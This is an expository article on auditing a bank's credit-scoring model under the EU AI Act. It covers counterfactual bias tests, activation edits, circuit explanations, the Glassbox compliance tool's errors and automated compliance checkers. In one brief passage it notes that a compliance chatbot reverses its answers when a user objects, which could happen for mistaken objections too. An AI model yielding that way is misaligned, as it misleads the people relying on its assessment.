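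**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Here **v** · **u** is the reading along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. If the averages were 4 and −2, the edit would set every candidate's reading to 1. The model still receives the name but can no longer use this reading to distinguish the groups. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together.

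The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. General knowledge scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. According to Karvonen and Marks, earlier work by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the race bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's average interview rate in the realistic setting, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main reason for such changes, can hardly explain the whole increase. The largest gap between groups that they report for any one model and prompt is about 15 points, and raising the lower group to the higher group's rate would increase the average by only half that. A bank would need to check for this kind of shift, because an edited loan model could treat both groups equally and still approve many more people who will not repay.

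The edit was most informative in a test without names. Karvonen and Marks added a line to each resume saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. That result alone could not establish why, because a college also suggests prestige, region and academic focus. But Karvonen and Marks had built the edit from scenarios that stated or suggested race in other ways, and it removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models were using the college as a sign of race.

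This does not prove that race caused the gap. The direction might also carry associated ideas such as social class, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they cannot isolate race as the only cause. An auditor could strengthen the test by repeating it with random directions, which should leave the gap in place. The same method could help if the bank's model reacts to postcodes and the bank says the model is responding to local house prices. Swapping postcodes would confirm that they affect the decision, and the edit could provide evidence about whether they do so because they suggest ethnicity.

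None of these edits required a circuit. Karvonen and Marks came closer to one when they used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to trace yes-or-no decisions back to learned features, hoping to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. Models in which features related to race or gender had more influence seemed to become more biased later. However, they had few models and many ways to analyse the data, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias warnings would fail gave inconsistent results.

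### Are behavioural tests sufficient for bias?

Seth and Sankarapu rate behavioural tests as sufficient for claims about bias, without mechanistic evidence. The hiring experiments support this for detecting bias. Counterfactual tests that changed a name or a college revealed the gaps, and even the internal edit's success could be measured only by counting interviews. Medical models provide similar evidence. Some of the flaws that Liu and Yang planted in their stroke models disadvantaged one group of patients, and their auditor found nearly all of them from predictions alone.

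Behavioural tests gave false reassurance when Karvonen and Marks used short prompts. These tests are sufficient only if the auditor tests the right groups and details, with prompts like those the bank uses. Automated searches reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain details, their software found 85% of these planted biases. The software can find a bias only if a person or the language model that generates its ideas suggests testing for it.

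Behavioural tests also reveal less about why a detail matters. The table shows which questions about a loan model each method can answer.

| Question | Name swap | Group rates | Internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the name alone change decisions? | Yes | No | Only together with a name swap |
| Do the groups get loans at different rates? | No | Yes | No |
| Does a postcode matter because it suggests ethnicity? | No | No | It can provide some evidence |
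| Is a difference between the groups justified? | No | No | No |

The third question matters mainly in cases of direct discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural method is not enough to establish the exact causal path, and cite Karvonen and Marks's internal evidence to support their findings.

### Do explanations help people find bias?

Many researchers have expected explanations to make AI fairer. The 2023 review *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* concludes that explainability strongly supports fairness. It cites, for example, a study of models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. Feature-importance scores showed that the models relied largely on facts the offenders could not change.

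Deck and colleagues examined 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types, from "achieving" fairness in general to improving people's perceptions of it. They found that the claims were often vague, did not state which idea of fairness they relied on, or exceeded what the explanation methods could do. Some articles, for example, treated a low importance score for race or gender as a sign that groups would get equal outcomes. Deck and colleagues point out that a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes, because other inputs can carry the same information and the groups may differ in ways that affect the decision. They don't reject explanations, but recommend that anyone who claims a fairness benefit specify the method, the kind of fairness and who benefits.

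Their survey covers articles found by 2022, and later work has tested some of the claims. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 versions of methods that score how much each word contributes to a prediction. The models classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the researchers replaced words about one group with words about another, for example "Black" with "White", and measured how much the prediction changed. They then checked whether the explanation had given those words a high score in the comments where the prediction changed a lot.

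The best explanation methods were useful for finding unfair decisions. On race, the highest correlation was 0.66 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger model. One of the most successful methods, occlusion, hides a word and measures how the output changes, so it is close to a counterfactual test. The explanations also did better than language models asked to judge whether a prediction was biased. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those were less biased on average than the rest.

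Explanations were much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler test of swapping the group words in a few hundred comments and measuring the changes. For Qwen3-4B, that test ranked the versions in the right order. A bank choosing between two loan models should therefore compare their decisions on applications with the group words swapped, rather than the weight their explanations give to sensitive words.

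*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* also compares explanation methods on comprehensiveness, a faithfulness score that measures the effect of masking words. For BERT, the method with the highest comprehensiveness had a correlation of 0.40 with bias, while the method with the second-lowest comprehensiveness had the highest correlation, 0.66. The result does not transfer directly to circuits, because the experiment masked words rather than attention heads. Still, it suggests that a high faithfulness score should not be treated as evidence that an explanation would expose discrimination, since the score covers all the words in a comment and the bias may depend on only one.

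The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the fairness of explanations as a separate subject from the fairness of predictions. By that standard, explanations that are accurate less often for one group than for another would be unfair even if both groups had the same approval rate.

Evidence on whether people can use explanations to spot bias is limited. In a small study for *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, six people looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured bias was 0.43 with the best explanation method and −0.08 with the worst. It was only 0.12 with the method they found easiest to interpret, so an explanation that is easy to interpret does not necessarily help people detect bias. Participants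 always saw an explanation before rating, so the study does not show how well they would have done without one.

Other user studies measure whether people feel a system is fair. Deck and colleagues quote one in which people tended to consider a system fair when its output was positive, almost regardless of how it was explained. In another, people considered a system less fair when explanations helped them understand that a distribution was biased. A bank could therefore find that its customers are satisfied with its explanations without learning whether its decisions are biased.

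### Who should produce the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. In a cooperative situation, everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when the bank's engineers look for a fault in their own model. In an adversarial one, the parties' interests conflict, as when a refused applicant wants to know whether she has grounds for a complaint and the bank would prefer that she had none.

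An explanation method rarely produces a single right answer. Bordt and colleagues applied four common methods to the same decision about one person, and the methods disagreed about which facts had mattered most. In a well-known German credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 different changes that would each have altered the decision for a typical applicant. An honest engineer can choose the most helpful of these, but an audited party can also make the explanations it supplies look innocent.

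An examiner can check whether the bank's explanations are consistent with the model's decisions only if she can submit applications to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that with this access, she might as well ignore the explanations and test for discrimination directly, using applications and fairness measures she chooses. They add that researchers still need to work out exactly what she can establish this way, and that even full access to the code and data would be of little use without enough staff and time.

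Their argument concerns methods that explain single decisions from a table of facts such as age and income. They expected simpler, inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this. Circuit explanations differ because an auditor with the weights can repeat the patching and may refute the caption. But a circuit depends on many choices, such as the corrupted prompt and the ablation method. In the tiny XOR network, dozens of circuits fitted perfectly. If the bank makes all of those choices, much of the objection still applies.

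It therefore makes sense for the bank's engineers to trace circuits for their own use, but the supervisor has good reason not to accept the results as evidence of fairness. The examiner can still test the bank's explanation on edited applications. If those tests contradict it and the real reason is in dispute, she can ask for the weights and run a test of the model's internals that she has designed herself.

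## Compliance files written or checked by software

The bank can use software to write its compliance file. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing one AI system takes up to two and a half days and costs about €7,500. A small lender would not want to repeat that after every update. Some programs now draft the documentation, others assess it, and a few collect evidence while developers train the model.

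### From one prompt to "COMPLIANT"

Mahale, who ran the experiment with six attention heads in GPT-2 small, developed the drafting tool Glassbox as a student research project in Germany. The legal notices in the manual for version 4.3.0 describe it as a documentation aid and research instrument, and make the provider responsible for reviewing, completing and signing its drafts. They also state that Glassbox is not a commercial product and has no registered business behind it. The same manual offers enterprise support with legal indemnification from €24,000 a year, so a bank that wanted this protection would first need to establish who would provide it.

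Mahale has published the tool's formulas, grade boundaries and bug fixes, which makes it possible to follow one loan prompt through every step.

The user enters a prompt and two possible answers and marks one as correct, for example "Denied" for an applicant who earns €42,000 and has missed three payments. Marking the other answer as correct would only change the sign of the logit difference.

The software then looks for the heads that matter, using attribution patching. Instead of patching each head in turn, it estimates what patching would do:

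effect of a head ≈ gradient · (clean value − corrupted value)

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference responds to a small change in the head's output. This requires only three passes through the model. As in Mahale's experiment, the circuit's sufficiency is the sum of its heads' effects divided by the clean logit difference. The software labels the result as approximate.

The quick method can approximate sufficiency poorly. On the sentence about Mary and John, it gives GPT-2 small a score of 80%, while the exact method, which runs the circuit by itself, gives about 100%. For GPT-2 large, the figures are 18% and about 34%. On GPT-2 small, the exact method takes 8.4 seconds and the quick one takes 1.8, so a bank has no good reason to put the quick score in its file.

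Next, the software combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness into an F1 score and assigns a letter grade. An A requires an F1 of at least 0.80, a B at least 0.65 and a C at least 0.50. The manual reports that GPT-2 small scored 0.61 on a credit prompt and received a B, but by the manual's own boundaries that score is a C. The difference matters because a B comes with the advice "monitoring required" and a C with "human oversight required". The AI Act requires both monitoring and human oversight for every high-risk system, whatever grade its circuit gets.

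Other scores in the documentation don't add up either. One line gives a sufficiency of 1.00, a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.64. The harmonic mean is

2 × 1.00 × 0.22 / (1.00 + 0.22) ≈ 0.36

which is the F1 in Mahale's paper, and a D. An F1 of 0.64 would need a comprehensiveness of about 0.47, so the number may have come from a different run. The line also attributes the scores to Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, although the paper measured six. Elsewhere in the manual, the Mary and John sentence has an F1 of 0.49 and a C, which should be a D. But the sufficiency and comprehensiveness printed beside it, 0.80 and 0.37, give 0.51, so in this case the letter may be right and the F1 wrong. A demonstration on one of Glassbox's websites gives the same sentence an F1 of 0.89 and an A.

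These figures are from documentation, and the code itself may calculate correctly. But a bank's file would contain the same kinds of figures, similarly copied between reports, slides and web pages. Anyone checking the file should recalculate every score that depends on other scores, which takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

### An accuracy threshold that Article 15 does not contain

Glassbox also uses fixed rules to write sentences for compliance officers. In the manual's example, the headline for a circuit with an F1 of 0.73 ends "Meets Article 15(1) accuracy threshold". The manual describes the threshold, 0.65, as derived from that article.

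Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. Even if it did, a circuit's F1 would be the wrong quantity to compare with it, because a model that refused every applicant could still have a circuit with an F1 of 0.73. The legal notices correctly state that the grades do not determine whether a system meets Article 15, but an officer who sees the headline on a dashboard may never scroll down to them.

Finally, the software assigns an overall status. In the manual's example, it assembles the results into an "evidence vault" and reports "COMPLIANT" with a pass rate of 0.875, so at least one check in eight must have failed. The example also lists the sections of Annex IV that the vault covers, but omits section 5, which in the Act is risk management. But in the tool's JavaScript version, the most favourable status possible is "conditionally_compliant".

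A single overall status does not show which check failed. If all checks count equally, a missing version number lowers the pass rate as much as a failed discrimination test. Listing the failed checks and missing sections would be more useful, with the conclusion left to the person who signs the declaration of conformity.

### Headings that differ from Annex IV

The manual describes its report as covering all nine sections of Annex IV, and the second website lists eight. Neither set matches the Act.

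| Point | Annex IV | Manual | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description | General description | System description |
| 2 | Design, development and testing | Design and development | Risk classification |
| 3 | Functioning and control | Monitoring and control | Monitoring and control |
| 4 | Choice of performance metrics | Explainability assessment | Data and training provenance |
| 5 | Risk management | Data requirements | Bias and fairness testing |
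| 6 | Changes over the lifecycle | Risk assessment | Lifecycle management |
| 7 | Standards | Accuracy metrics | Explainability |
| 8 | Declaration of conformity | Declaration of conformity | Human oversight |
| 9 | Monitoring after launch | Post-market monitoring | None |

The Act prescribes the contents and not the headings, so a different order would do little harm if all the content were there. But neither set of headings includes the standards the provider has applied. A supervisor who turned to point 7 of the bank's file would find accuracy figures or a circuit, and could easily miss that the list of standards was absent.

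In the basic example, the user supplies the model's name, its purpose, the provider's name and address, the sector and the analysis of one prompt. Nobody could work out from these facts how the bank selected its training data, what risks it identified or who can overrule the model. Unless the bank's staff write the sections on these subjects, those sections will be empty or contain text that would suit any lender.

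The claims on the websites go much further than those in the notices. Glassbox's other website calls the output "court-ready" and "Accepted by EU notified bodies", and states that point 2(d) of Annex IV requires circuit-level documentation. Point 2(d) is about training data, and notified bodies do not normally assess credit-scoring systems. The site also advertises "100% Annex IV sufficiency", which reads as a statement about the law. The 100% is presumably the sufficiency score from Mahale's experiment, which measured a difference between two logits.

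The maximum fine also varies. The website lists it as €30 million or 6% of turnover, and one part of the manual lists it as €35 million or 7%. Another part has the correct figure for these duties, €15 million or 3%. A compliance officer deciding which passages to trust could start by checking the fines, because they are easy to look up.

### A bias score that never changed

A recent patch to Glassbox fixed an error in one of its bias tests. The test was supposed to measure how strongly a model associates certain words with a group, but in one mode it averaged the probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Those probabilities always add up to 1, so the average is always 1 divided by the vocabulary size. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the score would have been about 0.00002 for any prompt, however biased the model was.

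Mahale found the error and published the correction. But a bank that had used the test before the correction could still have the meaningless score in its file. The file therefore needs to record the version of every tool that contributed to it, so the bank can find and repeat the affected tests.

The bank could have caught this error without reading the code by running the test on both its real loan model and a version built to refuse every applicant from group B. Identical scores would have exposed the problem. Before the bank relies on any automated check, it should confirm that the check fails a model with a known fault.

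Thresholds can also mislead by hiding results that fall below them. The manual's example of a fairness test compares "male applicant" with "female applicant" and finds a gap of 0.12 in the probability of an answer, which the software does not flag. Such a gap might not change any decisions, but a reader who saw only "not flagged" would not know it existed.

The package does have some good safeguards. One blocks analysis of fewer than 20 prompts and warns below 50, which its developer says is meant to prevent misleading compliance reports. It can also calculate how many prompts a study needs, for example 126 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. Another tests a circuit on prompts held back from the search. But the manual's compliance example uses neither safeguard and produces a report from one prompt. Because users have to remember to call the safeguards, the people who need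 them most are likely to leave them out.

### Twelve compliance checkers

Most tools that claim to check compliance with the AI Act do not examine a model's internals. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such compliance checkers and studied 12 in detail in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Of the 12, eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material. One of the questionnaires had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

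None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. If the bank misunderstood a question about biometric identification, the tool would base its conclusion on that mistake. A user who wanted a lower risk level could also try different answers until the tool gave one.

The tools were much better at classifying systems than at assessing them. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited practices and high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for data, documentation, oversight and accuracy. This is partly because some tools are meant only to find a system's risk level. The bank already knows that credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so its difficult work is meeting those requirements, which most of the tools don't cover.

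Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, including software for screening CVs and a spam filter, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The shortest reports averaged 46 words and the longest 1,023. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 83% for the European Commission's own checker. Scientific texts scored between 13% and 23% on similar measures, though legal advice needs more qualification. The researchers object that the reports seldom distinguished between facts the user could supply and uncertainty in the law.

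The reports also contained 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", and 168 of these did not tell the user what to do. Many just restated a duty. The bank could act on an instruction like "compare approval rates by age group and record the result", but a sentence like "you must ensure appropriate data governance" would not tell it what steps to take.

One chatbot, running on GPT-4o, wrongly classified a system as prohibited. When the chatbot ran on GPT-5, it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, it called a system prohibited, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. A tool that changes its answer after a valid objection could also do so after a mistaken one. A bank that files a chatbot's conclusion should include the whole conversation and the name of the underlying model.

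### Language models as assessors

Marino and colleagues built a test of whether a language model could read documentation like the bank's and judge whether it meets the Act. Real technical documentation is mostly confidential, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The model first invented systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring. For each use, the researchers then gave it one of five articles, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight or accuracy, and told it whether and how the system should breach that article. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches.

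Six people with legal training rated the excerpts, with three raters per excerpt. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, with a median score of 4 out of 5.

Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. The researchers measured each model's agreement with the median expert using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely, at 0.863, and was within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini agreed least, at 0.624. It gave a higher score than the median expert on 54.2% of excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed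 less well with the experts on every other measure.

The high scores need careful interpretation because the experts often disagreed. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one strict and one lenient rater, and leaving them out would have raised alpha to 0.786. The largest disagreement was over risk management in a credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would have matched it, even though one of the three experts thought a breach very likely. A bank using a model to screen its own documentation would do better to look for the objection that the strictest reader might raise.

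The test also measures something narrower than compliance, because the experts judged only the text. The systems were fictional by design, yet 111 of the experts' 360 ratings were the top score, including 13 of the 45 for credit scoring. Well-written documentation can therefore rate highly without a system behind it. If the bank described tests it had never run, neither a lawyer nor a language model could tell from the description alone. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get a favourable assessment from a model.

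*Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to help bring documentation written by people into line with Article 11, according to Marino and colleagues. This makes more sense for the bank than asking a model to write the whole file. Its engineers know how they trained the loan model, and a language model can point out that they forgot to describe where the data came from. It may also offer a plausible paragraph to fill the gap, which the engineers should check and delete if nobody can confirm it.

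### Evidence in a format software can read

A different approach is to record evidence automatically during training. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL for this purpose. OSCAL is a format from the US standards institute NIST that cloud companies use to document their security when they sell to the federal government. Cilla Ugarte works for Venturalítica, the company that makes the software.

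A compliance officer writes the rules in a file that software can read. Each rule names a measurement, a threshold and what should happen if the model fails: record the failure, send a warning or stop the training. The researchers added 16 fields for AI, including links to the risk a rule addresses and a justification for its threshold. As the model trains, the software records which code ran, which program versions it used and a digital fingerprint of the data and the weights. It then writes the results in the same format and opens a task for every failure.

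The researchers tried this on a standard German credit dataset of 1,000 people, with five rules. Before training, the software checked the balance of good and bad borrowers and compared outcomes by gender and by age. The age ratio was 0.286, below the threshold of 0.50, so a blocking rule would have stopped training. The researchers then reweighted the data to reduce the gender difference. After training, accuracy was 79.5% and the difference between men and women was 1.2 percentage points, so the model passed both remaining rules.

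Neither of those two rules concerned age. The correction targeted only gender, and the researchers acknowledge that the age disparity persisted and would need another round of work. The software kept an open task for that disparity, which is an advantage over a report that someone could quietly edit. But if the officer had not written the first age rule, every result would have been a pass.

A machine-readable format does not ensure that the values in it are correct, as the gender ratio shows. The paper's table gives the ratio as 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.80. The text gives "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which fails. The dataset classes 300 of its 1,000 people as bad credit risks, and the two rates appear to be the shares of women and men classed that way. If so, "positive" means a bad risk. The threshold comes from a rule about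 how often people get a favourable outcome, so the relevant shares would be those of good risks, 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, which give a ratio of 0.90. A program that validates only the format would accept any of the three ratios, because each is a number in the correct field.

The rule's justification has a similar problem. It cites the American four-fifths rule, which is for hiring and does not govern loans. The field is filled in and the source is real, so it takes a person who knows the law to notice the mistake.

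### Rules in the deployment pipeline

Software teams usually run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code, and block the release if a test fails. Compliance checks can run at the same point. The EU AI Act Compliance Kit, a small open-source package, classifies a system, checks it and writes a report as one step in this process. For the bank, this would prevent a common failure in which an engineer retrains the model and nobody updates the compliance file.

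An example in Glassbox's manual blocks a release if the circuit's F1 drops below 0.40. An F1 of 0.45 would pass, although the same manual grades that score D and describes the explanation as insufficient. The manual suggests giving a notified body the logs showing that the model passed at every release. Those logs would show only that the score was never below 0.40 on the chosen prompt when the releases were checked.

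Developers under pressure can also lower a threshold or replace a prompt that causes failures. The pipeline can show this if it records every rule change and keeps the failed runs. The bank should have someone outside the development team approve such changes. An auditor would learn more from the two failed releases and the team's response to them than from the ninety-eight that passed.

Ladex, a tool that lists the components of an AI system, separates facts that software can look up, such as licences and known security flaws, from those it cannot, such as where the training data came from. It marks a missing fact of the second kind as undocumented until a person supplies and signs a statement. A marked gap in the bank's file is better than a generated paragraph about data governance because a supervisor can see what to ask for.

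### Claims that cite stored evidence

Even a complete set of records does not show what the bank is trying to prove with them. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power have long written assurance cases, which break a broad claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Software can store such a case as a graph and reject any claim without a citation to an item in the archive.

The bank could put its claim about applicants' names at the top of such a graph, with narrower claims about borderline applicants and rare names below it. For the claim about borderline applicants, it could cite the results of 3,000 paired applications and identify the results file by its fingerprint. If the bank retrained the model, the software could mark every claim that relied on the old version.

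This would have prevented some of the errors in the examples above. A sentence about Article 15 would have needed a link to a test of the model's accuracy, and an F1 score would have needed links to the two numbers it was calculated from. But the software can check only that a link exists, not whether the evidence supports the claim. The graph would be complete even if the bank attached the diagram of fourteen heads to the claim about rare names.

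| Automatic check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every field has content | Someone, or some program, filled it in | The description of the data would suit any bank |
| The file follows the format | Other software can read it | A ratio compares refusals instead of approvals |
| The fingerprint matches | Nobody has changed the item since the bank recorded it | The item was wrong from the start |
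| The signature is valid | The holder of a particular key signed the item | The signer did not understand it |
| The score meets the threshold | The calculation gave a high enough number | The threshold comes from a rule about something else |
| Every claim cites an item | The item is in the archive | The item does not support the claim |

Each entry in Glassbox's audit log includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering a single old entry breaks the chain. But someone who controls the whole log could replace it with a new chain with different contents. To guard against that, the bank could send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every month.

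These checks take little effort and remove a lot of tedious work. An auditor who knows that nothing has changed since March, and which test supports each claim, can spend the time saved on examining the tests. For example, she might open the file cited for the claim about rare names and count the rare names in it.

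## What auditors, lawyers and practitioners say they need

Researchers have interviewed auditors, lawyers, engineers and supervisors about what they need from explanations and documentation. None of these studies reports showing anyone a circuit explanation, so they are evidence of what people ask for but not of whether such an explanation would help them.

### Reasons for different readers

For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) contacted 50 people and interviewed eight experts in Europe about explainability under the AI Act. The eight were a legal researcher, two consultants, a data engineer, the head of an AI training company, an account executive and two researchers in language technology. All had at least five years' experience, but the paper lists nobody from a bank or a notified body.

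The experts had no shared definition of explainability. Most thought an explanation has to suit its reader and the field where the system is used. One complained that SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, is too technical for most end-users. A loan officer would probably find a diagram of fourteen attention heads even less useful, because SHAP at least refers to facts such as income.

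*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes a better case for the diagram. It argues that people who investigate accidents or check compliance want the true reason for a decision, taken from inside the model, and that they may tolerate a difficult explanation because they care so much about understanding it. The argument is conceptual and does not draw on interviews, but it is compatible with what the eight experts said, since applicants and supervisors can get different explanations.

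### Unclear rules and scarce skills

The eight experts named three main obstacles: the Act does not specify what counts as transparent, few organisations have people who can use explanation methods properly, and interpretable models tend to be less accurate. Several feared that companies would respond to vague rules with superficial explanations.

The interview guide may have encouraged the answer about accuracy. It asked whether explainability conflicts with priorities such as system performance, and how to balance "this tradeoff". The tradeoff also applies less to circuit tracing than to using simpler models, because tracing a circuit leaves the model unchanged. The bank would face it only if it replaced its model with one designed to be interpretable.

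The skills shortage is a bigger problem for circuits. Lan and colleagues built a tool in which a language model checks whether a written circuit explanation contains evidence for each item on a checklist. This could help a compliance officer notice that nobody had ablated the heads, but it would not help her judge whether an ablation had been done correctly.

The experts recommended rules for particular sectors, explanations designed around their users, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision. They also favoured hybrid methods, which pair an accurate model with a simpler explainer. These methods need care because the explainer can produce a plausible reason that the model did not use.

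Dhaini and colleagues report that the later interviews raised no new themes, but with only eight interviewees, they could easily have missed some. Even a random sample of eight would miss a concern shared by one expert in ten 43% of the time (0.9^8).

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found similar frustration with the rules. It drew on 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors, from 24 organisations including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. One participant asked, "What are we auditing for?" Another described a gap between engineers and legal and compliance staff.

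A participant from a large technology company wanted guidance with three levels: a legal minimum ("must"), precise and feasible methods ("should") and ideal practice ("could"). For the loan model, a regulator might put accuracy figures for each group under "must", name swaps under "should" and a circuit explanation under "could", which would tell a small lender what to do first.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) turn experts' ratings of explanation methods into a compliance score. A bank could use the score to choose between methods, but a high score would not establish compliance because the Act sets no pass mark for explanations.

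### Plenty of tools for evaluation

Ojewale and colleagues also collected 390 tools that people use, or could use, in AI audits and sorted them by audit stage.

| Stage | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 | Statements of principle, checklists |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Accuracy tests, fairness tests, explanation methods |
| Discovering harms | 43 | Databases of incidents |
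| Collecting data | 42 | Programs that copy data from websites |
| Campaigning for change | 13 | Networks of advocates |
| Getting access through the company | 12 | Controlled interfaces to a model |
| Communicating results | 2 | Software for displaying datasets |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract that counts over 400 tools, likewise describes harms discovery and communication as neglected.

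Circuit-tracing software belongs with the performance tools, where auditors already have the most choice. It does little for harms discovery because a circuit search starts from a behaviour that someone has already picked. If nobody at the bank suspects that the model penalises career breaks, nobody will trace a circuit for that behaviour. People who were refused loans might raise the problem, and several of the auditors wanted better ways to involve the people a system affects.

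Most of the interviews (22 of 27) were North American, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts. They searched for tools in English and stopped in September 2023, so newer compliance software is missing. The shortage of communication tools may partly result from how the researchers defined tools, since auditors can publish results with ordinary word processors and websites.

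### Evidence auditors can trust

Many of the 35 practitioners wanted better data more than better explanations. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and how to use them. Others reported that companies often didn't say how they had sampled their data, which version of a model they had tested or why they had designed the model as they did.

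Some also doubted the explanation methods. SHAP was the most popular performance tool on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but one auditor at a start-up was not convinced that some monitoring and validation methods were valid. Proprietary tools are also harder to inspect, and about 42% of the explanation tools in the collection were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools.

Another auditor's criticism is that testers who change a model's inputs may create combinations that no real user would have. The corrupted prompts used to study circuits can do the same. If the bank changes an applicant's credit score from 620 to 780 but leaves three missed payments in the text, the patching results may reflect how the model handles a very unusual person. The bank should check that its altered applications resemble real ones.

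The practitioners disagreed about inside access. One from a civil-society group wanted a way to force companies to hand over data, and complained that companies usually let in only people willing to praise them. A journalist thought inside access could be "a trap" because it gives a limited view, and preferred to analyse outputs, which are what affect people. Access to the weights would be more useful to the bank's auditor if she were also free to publish her findings.

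Auditors also want results that other people can reproduce. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies this standard to circuits, arguing that a circuit account in a compliance file has value only if a second analyst with the same system and tool would file a compatible one. Its experiments varied seven choices in the circuit search and translated the resulting circuits into statements for Annex IV. Disagreements remained whichever single choice the researchers standardised.

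### People and processes behind the model

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces an assurance process that examines both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. The assessor first identifies the people in each role, from leaders and developers to users and people the system affects. A responsibility matrix sets out what each role should do at each stage. After interviewing these people and collecting documents, data and code, the assessor grades the organisation's process and its results separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

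One possible overall rating is that the assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation. If the bank rents its model and cannot provide the weights, its auditor can use this rating to report the lack of access as a finding instead of avoiding mention of it.

The researchers tried the process on two real systems, interviewing four people about a company's abandoned tool for tagging business documents and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance that was still in testing. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen using AI, and a designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how its recommendations affected people but had no way to find out. Even a perfect circuit explanation of either model would not have revealed these problems.

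The interviews also showed that teams can quickly lose knowledge about their systems. Three teams in succession had worked on the housing tool, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Verma and colleagues note that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once. If the engineer who chose the bank's training data leaves without writing down the reasons for the choice, the bank may never be able to recover those reasons.

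The results of this early test are tentative. The framework's designers ran both trials themselves. They did not collect data, performance records or documentation, so they tested the process half of their method much more than the results half. Six outside experts, three of them with experience at large financial companies, thought the method would be usable, but they based this on a ten-minute presentation. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. A university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services, provided some of the funding.

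### A credit model in an internal auditors' guide

Banks' internal auditors already have some guidance on explanation methods. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, consultants at Protiviti, compare eleven methods, none of which traces circuits. They say that an explanation does not make a decision legitimate, and they advise auditors to check whether users understand the explanations and have the authority to overrule the model.

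The article suggests that the auditor may need to add explanations to a system that has none. Adding them can be a good way to test a model, but an auditor who installs a permanent control and later reviews it is checking her own work. The article goes too far in arguing that every AI system needs explanations of individual outputs because anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. The right to complain is broad, but the Act's right to an explanation covers only certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

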